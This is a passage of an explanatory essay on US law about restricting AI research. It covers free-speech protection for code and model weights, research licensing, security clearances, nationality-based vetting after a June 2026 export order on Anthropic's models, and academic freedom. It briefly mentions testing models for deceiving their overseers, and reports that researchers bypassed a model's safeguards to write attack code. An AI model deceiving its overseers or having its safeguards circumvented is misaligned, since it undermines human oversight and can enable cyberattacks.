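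Accounts of what happened next also differ. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, so the opinion is not binding. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department then settled with Bernstein, while Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. A footnote in a 2026 ruling by the Third Circuit, another appeals court, mentions neither and describes the rehearing as "ultimately withdrawn as moot", meaning that the judges had nothing left to decide. The ruling is attached to *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), a court filing by Defense Distributed, a company that publishes gun designs. The government had amended the export rules before the next appeals court ruled on them, and EFF credits Bernstein's lawsuit with the change.

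In that next case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared a program to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. The judges did not ask whether anyone had used a particular program to communicate. They thought a program's function should matter only when a court considers whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

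### How good a reason the government needs

American courts mainly use two tests to judge laws that restrict speech. Strict scrutiny applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a law must be substantially related to an important interest and leave people other ways to communicate.

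In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny. Courts have counted highway safety and saving energy as important interests, so preventing an AI disaster would surely qualify. Neither test requires near certainty of harm, unlike Stewart's test for blocking a publication.

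*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how little intermediate scrutiny may protect a programmer. The defendant had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and Congress had banned the distribution of such tools. The Second Circuit treated both kinds of code as speech when one programmer uses them to inform another, but held that commands to a computer are never speech. It upheld the ban, reasoning that Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not any idea in it.

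Other defendants have also failed with the argument that code is speech. In 2008 an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions used that defence, and the judge let the charges stand. Mark and Scher conclude that courts side with the government because they accept its interest in regulating what software does, not because they think software can never be speech. A government that wanted to ban a learning algorithm would probably rely on the same distinction and say it objected only to what the program did when run.

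### Files for printing a gun

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, took a narrower view of code's protection as speech in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

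Judge Cheryl Krause rejected that argument for a three-judge panel. She wrote that code can be speech, but whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Purely functional code gets no protection. She rejected the comparison with music because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose. To show that being informative is not enough for protection, she borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. He pointed out that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but that does not make bank robbery protected speech.

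Under Krause's test, a court considers what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates, if anything. The complaint failed because it gave too few facts to answer these questions. It listed plain-text notes on firearms law alongside technical design files, without explaining which files the New Jersey law covered or what ideas they conveyed. The plaintiffs had declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

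Defense Distributed describes the ruling as requiring "file-by-file pleading" of expressiveness. Krause did not use that phrase, and much of her criticism was that the plaintiffs had described a mixed collection too vaguely. But she said that different file formats could raise different issues, so an author with many kinds of file may have to explain several of them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported some good news for technology companies, because the court had confirmed that code can qualify for protection.

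In August the company asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit considers a program's function when it weighs the government's reasons, whereas the Third Circuit can use function to deny the program any protection before it reaches that step. The conflict looks real, but the petition also raises the question of whether the case belonged in Texas, so the Court could take the case without ruling on code.

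New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By 2 December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

According to Defense Distributed, a federal judge in Florida, outside the Third Circuit, adopted Krause's test two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary protection to CTRLPEW, another publisher of gun files, for lack of facts. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports that CTRLPEW has since expanded its lawsuit and that the plaintiffs describe the files as digital sculptures full of political satire, including a pistol design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. A judge may not find this persuasive, because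 the satire does not change what the file prints. An AI researcher would have an easier time, because she could truthfully say that she published her program to explain a method and let others check it.

### The dispute over model weights

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that people cannot read weights and do not use them to communicate ideas to each other. In his view, weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, much like object code. He distinguishes them from raw scientific data, which may deserve protection even though it is also unreadable, because people use weights mostly to run a model and not to describe the world.

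He allows for exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, a court would have to treat the act as partly expressive. A limit on sharing weights might also stop people from using a model at all. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, for example, even though players never read its object code. But most people use AI models over the internet, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

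Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models. He treats a model's weights as data that represents a huge body of human writing. Developers choose that writing, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the raw numbers, since nobody can read a digital photograph without software either.

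The comparison to a photograph is weak, because decoding a photograph gives back a picture that somebody chose to send, while a model gives answers that nobody chose in advance. Paradis accepts that weights generally do not convey separate, meaningful ideas, but replies that the Supreme Court has never required this and that it protects music without words. Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights in general. Paradis's argument is convincing against a law that tells developers which opinions to train into a model, but much less so against a rule that restricts any model able to help design a pathogen, whatever opinions it was trained to express.

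Mark and Scher also think weights are probably unprotected, but they disagree with Paradis about algorithms. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write and discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Paradis regards most algorithms as instructions, and would apply intermediate scrutiny at best to restrictions on them. He notes that courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for evading taxes, making drugs and committing murder for hire.

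A court could reconcile these positions by accepting that an algorithm is speech but applying only intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at its function, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program. If AI becomes cheap to train, the disagreement over algorithms will matter more than the one over weights, because the algorithm would be what made dangerous training possible.

### Requiring a licence to publish

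A government might prefer a licence, like the one at issue in Bernstein's lawsuit, to an outright ban. The law treats a duty to get permission before speaking as a kind of prior restraint, even if officials usually grant it. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right for the applicant to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Rules that concern only the time, place or manner of speech do not need all of these safeguards.

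A licence for learning algorithms would have trouble meeting these conditions. "Dangerous to national security" is too vague a standard. A rule covering any method that cuts the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of ten would be clearer, but officials would have to run the method to find out whether the rule applied. The researcher's algorithm takes three months to train a system, so an office that had to decide within two weeks could not finish the test. Refusing her for lack of results would make her prove that her work was safe, and having to approve the paper when time ran out would let through the methods the office was set up to stop.

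Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing the release of finished models. Officials could test a model for conduct unrelated to its opinions, such as deceiving its overseers. They admit that the line between conduct and speech is blurry, since a language model acts almost entirely by producing text. A test for bioweapon instructions depends on the content of that text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The standards would also have to be public, and the Trump administration's unpublished framework would not meet that requirement if officials made it compulsory.

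### One algorithm in four forms

A ten-page paper explaining the researcher's method has the strongest protection. A court order blocking its publication would have to meet Stewart's test, and a law that punished scientists for describing a learning method would probably face strict scrutiny because it would single them out for what they wrote. The government's best reply would be Paradis's point about instructions, since a paper on training AI partly consists of them. But the paper also explains why the method works and reports experiments that others can dispute, and most people who use it will have lawful purposes.

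Next she writes the method as 300 lines of Python, a common programming language, with comments for other researchers. The Sixth Circuit would call this speech without needing more facts. The Third Circuit would want facts about how the program is used, which she could supply. Her colleagues may understand the method better from the program than from the paper. But the program also runs, so the government could argue for intermediate scrutiny, as in the DVD case. The government would have a real chance of winning if it could show that the program let people train dangerous AI at home.

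She then trains a model and posts its weights. Printing ten billion weights at 500 to a page would take 20 million pages, and no reader would learn the method from them. Rozenshtein would generally leave this file unprotected, as would Mark and Scher. Paradis would protect it if she had trained the model on human writing, but he sets aside models of, for example, protein folding or Go. A brain-like system that had learned from cameras and a robot arm would presumably fall outside his argument too.

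Finally, she keeps the weights on her own server and lets people send questions to the model. She is now running a service, so a rule requiring her to test it before launch would be fairly easy to defend. But her customers have rights too. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat what people write with a language model as protected human speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. A ban on answering political questions would therefore be very hard to defend. Limits on who may use a model at all, such as the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, are harder to classify.

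Restricting chips does not raise these free speech problems, because hardware is not speech. As long as training a dangerous model takes a data centre, a government can restrict the chips, the model weights and access to the service, and let people publish whatever research they like. If one workstation were enough, keeping the weights secret would achieve little, because anyone who had read the paper describing the method could train their own model. The government would have to suppress the written description of the method, which is the form courts protect most. Even if a court let it ban the code, the ban would achieve almost nothing, because a competent programmer could rewrite the code from the paper.

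## Whether AI researchers can be vetted fairly, by clearance or by nationality

A government that can't easily stop a researcher from publishing can still try to control who does the research. Under American law, officials can either require a security clearance, which they grant after investigating the individual, or restrict everyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. In June 2026 the government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company's own foreign employees lost access the same day.

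### What a clearance investigation covers

An applicant for a clearance needs an employer or agency to sponsor them. They then fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about where they have lived, worked and studied, and about their relatives, debts, arrests, drug use and foreign travel. They must also name the foreigners with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years, which for a computer scientist who earned her doctorate in an international laboratory might include most of her friends.

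The health questions are narrower than many applicants fear. They cover matters such as court-ordered treatment, hospital stays for mental illness and a few serious diagnoses, but usually not ordinary counselling.

For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator interviews the applicant and then talks to colleagues, neighbours and sometimes a former spouse. An official weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances, alcohol and personal conduct. Under the guidelines, officials must consider the whole person but resolve any doubt in favour of national security, whereas in a criminal trial the accused gets the benefit of the doubt.

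After people receive a clearance, automated systems keep checking them against criminal, financial and other records. This continuous vetting has largely replaced the full reinvestigations that used to take place every five or ten years. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and new foreign contacts.

Staff of AI companies would mostly go through the clearance process for defence contractors. If the Department of Defense intends to refuse someone clearance, it sends them a written statement of reasons. The person can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and question witnesses, and then appeal to a board inside the department. This is a fairly good procedure for a national security decision, though officials can withhold secret evidence and the person usually can't do the classified work until the case is decided.

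The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million people with security clearances in October 2019. In early 2025 the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average. Published denial rates have usually been in the low single digits, and somewhat higher at some intelligence agencies. But those rates exclude people whom employers never sponsor because they expect a refusal, and applicants who give up waiting and take another job.

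### What the courts leave to the executive

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. The board could check little more than whether the Navy had followed its own procedures. The majority wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that it is up to the executive branch to predict who might betray a secret.

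People can still bring some constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay, and the Court let him argue that the dismissal was unconstitutional. But *Egan* would make a retaliation claim over a clearance much harder. Judge Lin examined the Department of War's motives because Anthropic was challenging a supply chain designation and a ban on its products, rather than a clearance decision. If an agency withdrew a researcher's clearance after she criticised it, government lawyers would argue that no court could review the decision, and she would have to defeat that argument before a judge considered the agency's motive.

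A clearance can also restrict what its holder may publish for the rest of their life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about its work before publication. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him, without hearing oral argument, to hand over everything he had earned from the book because he had broken the agreement.

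*Snepp* lets the government avoid the strict rules on prior restraint. The independent researcher who wants to post her algorithm on Friday has promised the government nothing, which is a large part of her defence. If she had once held a clearance for secret AI research, she might have to submit the paper and wait for an answer before publishing, even if she had the idea years later. Requiring clearances across the AI industry would put thousands of scientists in that position, restricting publication as well as access to the work.

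### What polygraphs add

Some agencies also require a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the test distinguished liars from truthful people much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners asked about a specific incident such as a theft. Screening is harder because examiners have no known incident to ask about, and few of the people they test have done anything wrong.

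The council gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a polygraph test. It assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported for screening. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

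Scher would treat even a weak result as a reason to investigate, but under guidelines that count doubt against the applicant, investigators could struggle to clear someone who failed for no apparent reason. If 50,000 AI staff were screened at the same strict setting, and the same share of them were spies, about 8,000 innocent people would fail, and an investigation would have to clear each of them.

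### What it would mean to clear an AI company

Estimates of the number of relevant researchers range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Adding 50,000 people would increase the number of clearance holders by only about 1%, so the clearance system could probably absorb them over a few years. Companies would find it harder, because if each person waited eight months before starting sensitive work, the delays would add up to more than 33,000 person-years. At a denial rate of 3%, 1,500 researchers would lose access to their field's most advanced work.

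Citizenship is the larger problem, because the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, with a narrow exception for foreigners with rare skills. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, reports a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure is not the share of foreign nationals, since it includes immigrants who have become citizens and could include Americans who studied abroad.

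AI companies don't publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals. If 40% of the 50,000 were, which is a guess, an ordinary clearance rule would shut out 20,000 people without anyone investigating them. The 3% denial rate for citizens would exclude about 900 of the remaining 30,000.

China is the most important source of AI research talent. According to a count cited by Just Security, 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of AI researchers educated in China, 72% worked at American institutions. A rule excluding them would harm American research, and many would probably return to work for China, the country the rule was meant to hold back.

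### Eighteen days in June 2026

Export law is quicker than a clearance because officials don't have to investigate anyone. If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Showing it to an engineer from Tehran who has since become Canadian therefore counts as an export to Canada. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes people on temporary work visas.

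Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about both models from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before releasing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including through deemed exports, so the requirement also covered its own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

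Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's account, traces the concern to researchers at Amazon who had bypassed those safeguards to find software flaws and write demonstration attack code. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws.

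On 23 June the customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government. The American company makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) adds that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them for dangers.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the whole order after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

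### Notice, reasons, breadth and remedy

Ninety minutes on a Friday evening is very little notice. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or restrict the model itself. An urgent danger could justify a short emergency order, but the department could have combined it with a prompt hearing.

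The reasons given were also thin. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The company couldn't tell from this what evidence it had to answer. Secrecy only partly excuses the omission, because Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance from its earlier defence work, so officials could probably have shown classified evidence to some of its staff.

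Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed other departments had not formally reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to. Reviewers might have asked why an order about Chinese and Russian spies also covered Canadian programmers, though a review would not have guaranteed a better decision.

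The order's worst fault was its breadth. One of the two legal provisions it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order applied to foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the provision unprecedented. The exemption on 26 June released all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the order at once. Officials could hardly have investigated each employee in two weeks, which suggests that they had never considered those employees individually dangerous.

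The department may also have stretched the meaning of export. A model's user sees its answers, not its weights or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that three of the department's advisory opinions treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The department's best counterargument is that a blanket bar could slow distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the rules exclude a program's object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The government's argument would be much stronger for the few employees who handle the weights.

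Relief from the order depended on bargaining. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, and it got the order lifted in 18 days. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue, as Legion did, that officials went beyond their powers altogether. An employee in San Francisco on a work visa had even fewer options. Nobody had accused her of anything she could rebut, and she regained access to the models when her employer made promises about its software. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, and Spencer Fane notes that the final letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

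Orders like this also spread nationality checks to companies that only use AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to identify foreign employees and contractors who could reach the models, even indirectly through other software. Employers can easily go too far with such checks. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against permanent residents and other non-citizens whom the law protects.

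### The thefts that vetting is meant to prevent

The government has good reason to worry about insiders at AI companies. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment summarised in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he secretly affiliated himself with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that he was convicted in January 2026 of stealing the secrets to benefit China.

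In the second case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper, and prosecutors say security staff later found a similar one in his bag. No court has tested these allegations, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

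Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said after the arrest that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage are "realities", but did not call the OpenAI case state-sponsored. He is right about the general danger, and a stolen training method would be worth more to a rival if it worked on cheap hardware.

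Neither case is a good argument for a rule based on nationality. The man arrested at OpenAI is a lawful permanent resident, so the June order would not have covered him. A limit on using AI models would not have stopped anyone from recording a meeting. Ding started copying files about three years after Google hired him, and a background check in 2019 could not have found companies he had not yet joined. Google might have stopped him sooner by watching for large uploads and undeclared outside jobs, and it could apply those checks to every employee with access to the same files.

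### What happened under the China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage for the Chinese government, in November 2018. Some of the cases were serious. In 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

But prosecutors also charged many academics who were not accused of spying or theft, mostly for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then, but this is not a final conviction rate because some of the others were abroad or awaiting trial. Even prosecutors who treated everyone alike would charge many Chinese people under a programme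 aimed at the Chinese government.

The outcomes of the academic cases are better evidence that something went wrong. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after prosecutors charged him with hiding his links to a Chinese university. His first trial ended without a verdict in 2021, and the judge then acquitted him because the evidence did not show that he meant to deceive anyone. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of four offences. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024, five years after his arrest.

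The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of racial bias, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. In 2024, the National Academies still thought the government needed to deal with the initiative's lingering effects.

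Hu and Tao eventually won because prosecutors had to prove their accusations in open court. In a clearance case, officials could have refused either man on suspicion alone, and under *Egan* no outside judge would normally have reviewed whether the suspicion was reasonable. People who lose their clearance don't go to prison, so the lower standard is easier to defend. But it also means that if officials made similar mistakes when vetting AI researchers, the public would probably never find out.

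### A ban on Chinese citizens

In January 2026, eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the 17 national laboratories, which do nuclear and AI research, instead of vetting them. According to ANI, an Indian news agency citing *The Epoch Times*, about 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work there in fiscal year 2024. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the Energy Department could never properly check so many applicants.

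Intimidation is the most serious of these points, because an honest scientist may give in if police threaten her parents, and a background check won't find a threat that nobody has made yet. But citizenship is a rough proxy for the family ties that create this risk. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is exposed to the same pressure, while a Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to California may be much less exposed.

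A ban would also turn away many people for each spy it kept out. If one in a hundred of the 3,200 were working for Chinese intelligence, a rate invented for illustration, the ban would exclude 32 spies and 3,168 other people. That might be acceptable in a laboratory that designs warheads. It is harder to accept across a whole industry, where most of the work is not secret and Chinese intelligence could recruit an American instead.

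The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argued in March 2026 that excluding people by nationality would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States. It proposed keeping research open by default, with tighter controls on a few clearly defined sensitive areas.

### Vetting according to access

A week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had taken a milder approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea when the industry objected.

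The same article sets out a way to match vetting to a person's access. Most employees would only have their immigration status and name checked against government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous checks. Companies would also log employees' exchanges with internal models.

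The questions about contacts would follow an existing rule for military technology, which covers regular travel to a country of concern, business there and continuing contact with its officials. Nationality alone would not decide the outcome, so a Chinese engineer with no such ties could pass and an American who secretly worked for a foreign rival could fail. This is a clear improvement on the June order, because people would be assessed individually and vetting would be concentrated on the jobs where one person could do the most damage.

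The vetting would not treat every nationality equally, though. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but not with Chinese citizens. A company would have to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee by name, submit a résumé, and keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decided. For military technology, the policy is to refuse applications for Chinese citizens outright. Just Security expects companies to keep Chinese staff off some weapons tests even if they do well in the vetting.

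Criteria that don't mention nationality can also count heavily against foreigners. *Risk Determination and Mitigation*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, includes foreign education, publications and conferences among its risk factors. A scientist who trained in Beijing and went to a conference in Singapore already has several of them. *The US government vetting paradox*, an opinion piece in Arab News, argues that such systems rate a person who has never left Idaho as the safest. That is exaggerated, but officials who simply counted foreign ties would come close to applying a test of national origin.

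The proposal's weakest point is how little it would tell researchers about the reasons for decisions on their access. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, lets employees see reports that outside investigators prepare about them for their employer. A witness from a group that works against economic espionage told the Senate that this rule can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes. Just Security therefore suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. It would also let Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs.

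That arrangement could leave an employee worse off than an applicant for a clearance, who gets a statement of reasons and a hearing. The company would say it was following government advice, and the government would say the company had decided. Giving the employee a summary of the concerns and an independent reviewer access to the secret file would fix much of this without exposing informants. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) includes a similar request for clear due process when agencies act over research security.

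The government had apparently not made any of this a general rule by early December 2026. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule announced on 16 November, but that rule covers foreign use of advanced chips over the internet, not the vetting of AI staff. Two weeks later, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that the government should take responsibility for the security of AI laboratories rather than leave it to the companies. If it did, officials rather than employers would be accountable for refusals, and researchers who lost access would at least know whom to challenge.

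## What academic freedom protects when university research is screened

Vetting would also cover university scientists, who claim academic freedom, a protection few other employees have. Most democracies endorse this freedom, but their courts differ on how far a scientist could use it to challenge a screening programme.

### What American courts have said

The US Constitution does not mention academic freedom, so judges have derived it from the First Amendment. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a contempt ruling against a Marxist economist who had refused to answer the state attorney general's questions about a university lecture. Ten years later, in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents*, the Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" and struck down New York rules that aimed to keep subversives out of public teaching jobs.

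Both cases were about professors' politics. The Court has never held that academic freedom entitles a scientist to do particular research, and some judges doubt that individual professors have the right at all. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), professors challenged a Virginia law that required state employees to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers, even for research. A federal appeals court upheld the law. It held that if the Constitution protects academic freedom beyond everyone's ordinary right to speak, the right belongs to the university. On that view, a university that agreed to screen its scientists would be exercising its own academic freedom, and the scientists could not invoke academic freedom to challenge the screening.

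Professors have ordinary free speech rights, which would make it hard for the government to ban a paper. But screening mostly determines who may enter a laboratory or receive a grant, and a court might not treat either as speech.

### The 1985 directive

American universities rely heavily on a presidential policy. In September 1985 Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) after scientists complained that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrict open research. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term includes both basic and applied research, as long as scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. It excludes industrial development and production,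 as well as research that companies keep to themselves.

The White House (1985) announced that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. This rule discourages officials from creating a middle category of research that is not secret but that scientists still can't discuss freely. An agency that funds work on learning algorithms has to either classify the project, which requires clearances, or leave the results open.

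But the directive is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. It also allows restrictions provided for by statute, so Congress could override it for AI. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. Even so, the policy has lasted, and the US Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) restated it for the armed services more than 20 years later.

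### Which AI research the export rules leave alone

The export rules contain two exclusions that give similar protection, whether or not someone works at a university. One covers published information, such as a paper or program that anyone can download. The other covers technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on doing so.

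Suppose a professor in Boston is developing a learning algorithm with a doctoral student from China. If the group is free to publish and plans to, the student can see the unpublished drafts and code without an export licence. If a chip company paid for the project in return for a veto over publication, the work would lose this exclusion from export control. A government contract that barred foreigners from the team would have the same effect, according to Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for its own staff. If the chip company lent the laboratory confidential designs, those would stay under export control because the exclusion covers only what the research produces.

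Without the exclusion, the professor would usually need a licence only if the algorithm were on a control list or if officials imposed a special requirement like the one on Anthropic's models. But the government could add learning algorithms to the list, and then whether she needed a licence would largely depend on the exclusion.

The rules could also penalise caution. If the professor decided that her algorithm was too dangerous to publish, showing it to her own student could become a deemed export because she no longer intended to publish it, even though posting it online for everyone would not count as one. A government that wanted scientists to keep dangerous methods to themselves would have to fix this first.

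### Europe's written guarantees

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint and that academic freedom shall be respected. Governments may limit this right by law if the limits are proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. The Charter binds member states only when they carry out EU law, so it would cover export controls on research but not every national screening programme.

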